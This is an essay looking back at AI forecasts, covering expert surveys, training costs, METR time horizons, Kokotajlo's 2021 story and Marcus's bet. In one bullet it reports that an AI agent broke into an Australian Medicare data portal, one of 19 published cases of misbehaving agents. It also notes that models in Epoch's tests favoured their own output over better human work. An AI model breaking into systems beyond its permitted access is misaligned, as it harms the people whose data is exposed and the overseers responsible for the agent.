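Researchers surveyed after ChatGPT's release moved their forecasts in the right direction. According to 80,000 Hours, the forecast date for simple Python code moved two years earlier, and AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by more than half. But the dates for the narrower tasks moved by only one year on average, although many of the forecasts had been off by several times that. In October 2023 respondents still expected AI to be two years away from writing simple Python code, even though GPT-4 had been writing it for seven months.

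Forecasts for mathematics barely changed between the two surveys, and the expected wait for publishable theorems stayed the same. These forecasts turned out to have the largest errors. ChatGPT had given forecasters little reason to revise them, since GPT-3.5 earned the lowest possible grade on a school calculus exam. Someone who updated only on what ChatGPT did well would have shortened their forecasts for writing and left their forecasts for proofs unchanged. Rapid progress in proofs came later, after developers had trained models to work through long chains of reasoning.

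Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to do every task better than human workers (HLMI) by 2047, three years before they expected it to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. These forecasts don't quite contradict each other, because human workers rarely solve such problems either, but they show how remote the achievement of November 2026 seemed to respondents.

Metaculus users may have made the opposite mistake. Just before ChatGPT's release, they expected weakly general AI in 2028. By spring 2023 they had brought this forward to January 2026, and in mid-2026 they expected it in September 2027. If the latest forecast is about right, the one from before ChatGPT was more accurate than the one from spring 2023. The delay may be due more to how the milestone is defined than to the pace of AI progress, since one system has to both play an old Atari game and hold a conversation, and developers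 have little reason to build one that does both.

The surveys' main forecasts can't be scored yet. The earliest date is 2027, by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving. If it hasn't arrived by then, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

### The cost of a training run

According to Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that Google spent $191 million on computing alone to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. On that estimate, AI developers passed the top of the forecast range about seven years early.

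A reader who had looked up the tournament's full report commented under the article that the experts had started with much higher figures. After discussion with the superforecasters, the experts lowered their figures considerably, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. On this question, the discussion made the experts' forecast less accurate.

Planned Obsolescence itself predicted in 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. That prediction is hard to check because developers seldom publish their costs, and estimates differ over whether to include the experiments before the final run. It was clearly closer than the tournament's forecast, though. The tournament's error matters for timelines because many forecasters expect progress to depend on spending. Someone who thought companies would need until 2030 to spend $180 million on a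 run had reason to expect slow progress, even if they judged ChatGPT's abilities correctly.

### The 2026 panel and METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

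When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

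The public's median proved too low within three weeks. The experts' median can be right only if no model gained another 18 minutes in the rest of the year, which is unlikely because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. More than three years after ChatGPT, the panel expected fast progress and probably still underestimated it.

Their longer forecast is stranger because it implies a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert expected this only by the end of 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that would mean one doubling in more than three years. Medians from two separate questions need not fit on one curve, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, expecting fast progress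 to end soon is the same habit that spoiled earlier forecasts.

### The USB stick

In December 2022 a sceptic commenting on *Updating my AI timelines* criticised Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, because the year was nearly over and no GPT model could order them a USB stick online. Kokotajlo replied that in his story people in 2022 only dreamed of such assistants, and that he expected ordering a USB stick to "work fine by 2024".

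He was slightly early. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a model that could operate a computer, and warned that it was error-prone. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could shop on websites. If "fine" means that an ordinary customer could rely on it, 2025 is a fairer date than 2024, though the sceptic's complaint still remained valid for only about two years.

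Kokotajlo had also underestimated the speed of progress. His story had AI mastering Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was beating most human players by November 2022. He conceded that he had overestimated the difficulty, though he noted that Cicero's opponents hadn't known they were playing a machine. He also conceded that he had probably overestimated how quickly AI propaganda would change society.

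They disagreed most about whether groups of model copies, which Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, would do useful work. The sceptic thought such groups would lose track and repeat themselves on any task that needed much context. The team of agents that worked on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is a clear counterexample, even though a mathematician guided it.

To their credit, the sceptic then set out what AI would still be unable to do in 2026:

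- **Work unsupervised where correctness matters.** This was half right. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, but engineers direct and review the work. OpenAI, however, had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 2026, including one that broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Developers had given agents more freedom than the sceptic expected, and some of the results were as bad as the sceptic feared.
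- **Handle more than short, self-contained tasks.** This was wrong by any ordinary meaning of "short". Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.
- **Leave the stage of "almost working".** More than a billion people use AI, so the sceptic was wrong about deployment. The prediction that the economic effects would stay small has held up better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

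Kokotajlo had foreseen that scoring would be difficult. He asked whether a long task meant a thousand steps of computation or a million, and whether the sceptic would accept 100,000 paying daily users as proof that a product worked. The sceptic gave examples instead of thresholds. They said it was plausible that an AI would find the best price for a particular laptop, but not that anyone would give an AI access to their bank account and tell it to buy a new laptop whenever a sufficiently better one came out. Many people would still hesitate to do that in 2026, as much from a lack of trust as from doubts about the AI's ability.

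Kokotajlo's boldest forecast, a median of about 2029 for AGI, is still unresolved. He struggled to name an important ability that AI would lack by the end of his story. His best candidate, controlling robots in messy, real surroundings, was a good guess.

### Critics with deadlines

Prominent critics have more often described limits on what AI can do than predicted dates. Browning and LeCun, for example, claimed that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. That claim has no deadline, and it is getting harder to test because the leading models also learn from images.

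Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests to settle it: following the plot of a film, answering subtle questions about a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He would lose if AI passed three of them. AI seems close to passing the proof test, since OpenAI and Anthropic now publish machine-checked versions of some of their models' proofs. It does not seem close to passing the kitchen test yet. Marcus could still win, though he probably did not expect AI to progress this far in mathematics.

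Optimists have also missed deadlines. Hinton has said that his 2016 forecast about medical images failed. A sceptic's record on one ability is not a good guide to their record on the next. Someone who doubted in 2016 that robots would soon fold laundry was right, but would have been wrong to doubt that AI would soon write essays.

### What still fails

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. When people graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also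 preferred their own output to better work by people.

The standard was high, and many competent outsiders might also fail it. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But two models with similar benchmark scores were 17 points apart, so a user comparing those scores could not have known that one was much better at this work. Anyone who forecasts from benchmarks risks missing such differences.

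These failures matter more than any number of proofs in judging whether HLMI has arrived, because HLMI covers every task and one ordinary task that AI can't do is enough to rule it out. Solving the Riemann hypothesis adds only one task to those AI can do. It is stronger evidence about how fast AI is progressing, because respondents in 2023 expected that task to be among the last AI would achieve.

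### Right dates and right reasons

An outcome can favour one forecaster over another even when neither was certain. Suppose that in 2023 Ana gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, and Ben gave 25%. The event was five times as likely on Ben's view:

0.25 / 0.05 = 5

Someone who had trusted Ana and Ben equally should now favour Ben's view by five to one. Ana may still have been reasonable, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

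The result doesn't show why Ben gave 25%. A conversation with ChatGPT may have convinced him that it understood him. Carla may also have said 25%, because she expected spending on training to grow and thought that training works best where a computer can check the answers. Both get the same credit for the proof, even if their reasons differed.

Ben's and Carla's reasons can be told apart only where they lead to different forecasts. If ChatGPT's conversation was a sign of general understanding, Ben should have expected fairly even progress across intellectual work. Carla should have expected mathematics and programming to run far ahead of work that is hard to mark, such as deciding which finding in a report matters. Actual progress looks more like Carla's forecast. This is weak support for her reason, because it is easy to invent a reason that fits once the results are known, and few people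 wrote down such a forecast in 2023.

Outcomes are even weaker evidence about understanding itself. On an ability-based account, proving the Riemann hypothesis would be close to the best possible evidence that a system understands some mathematics. On a model-based account, it also matters how the system found the proof, which the proof doesn't show. A proof-checking program can confirm every line without understanding any mathematics.

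Kokotajlo and the sceptic ran into this problem in 2022, when they disagreed about whether the chatbots of 2026 would understand anything. Kokotajlo asked what a lack of understanding would look like, and the sceptic answered with the three limits on what AI could do. The events of 2026 could settle only their disagreement about those limits.
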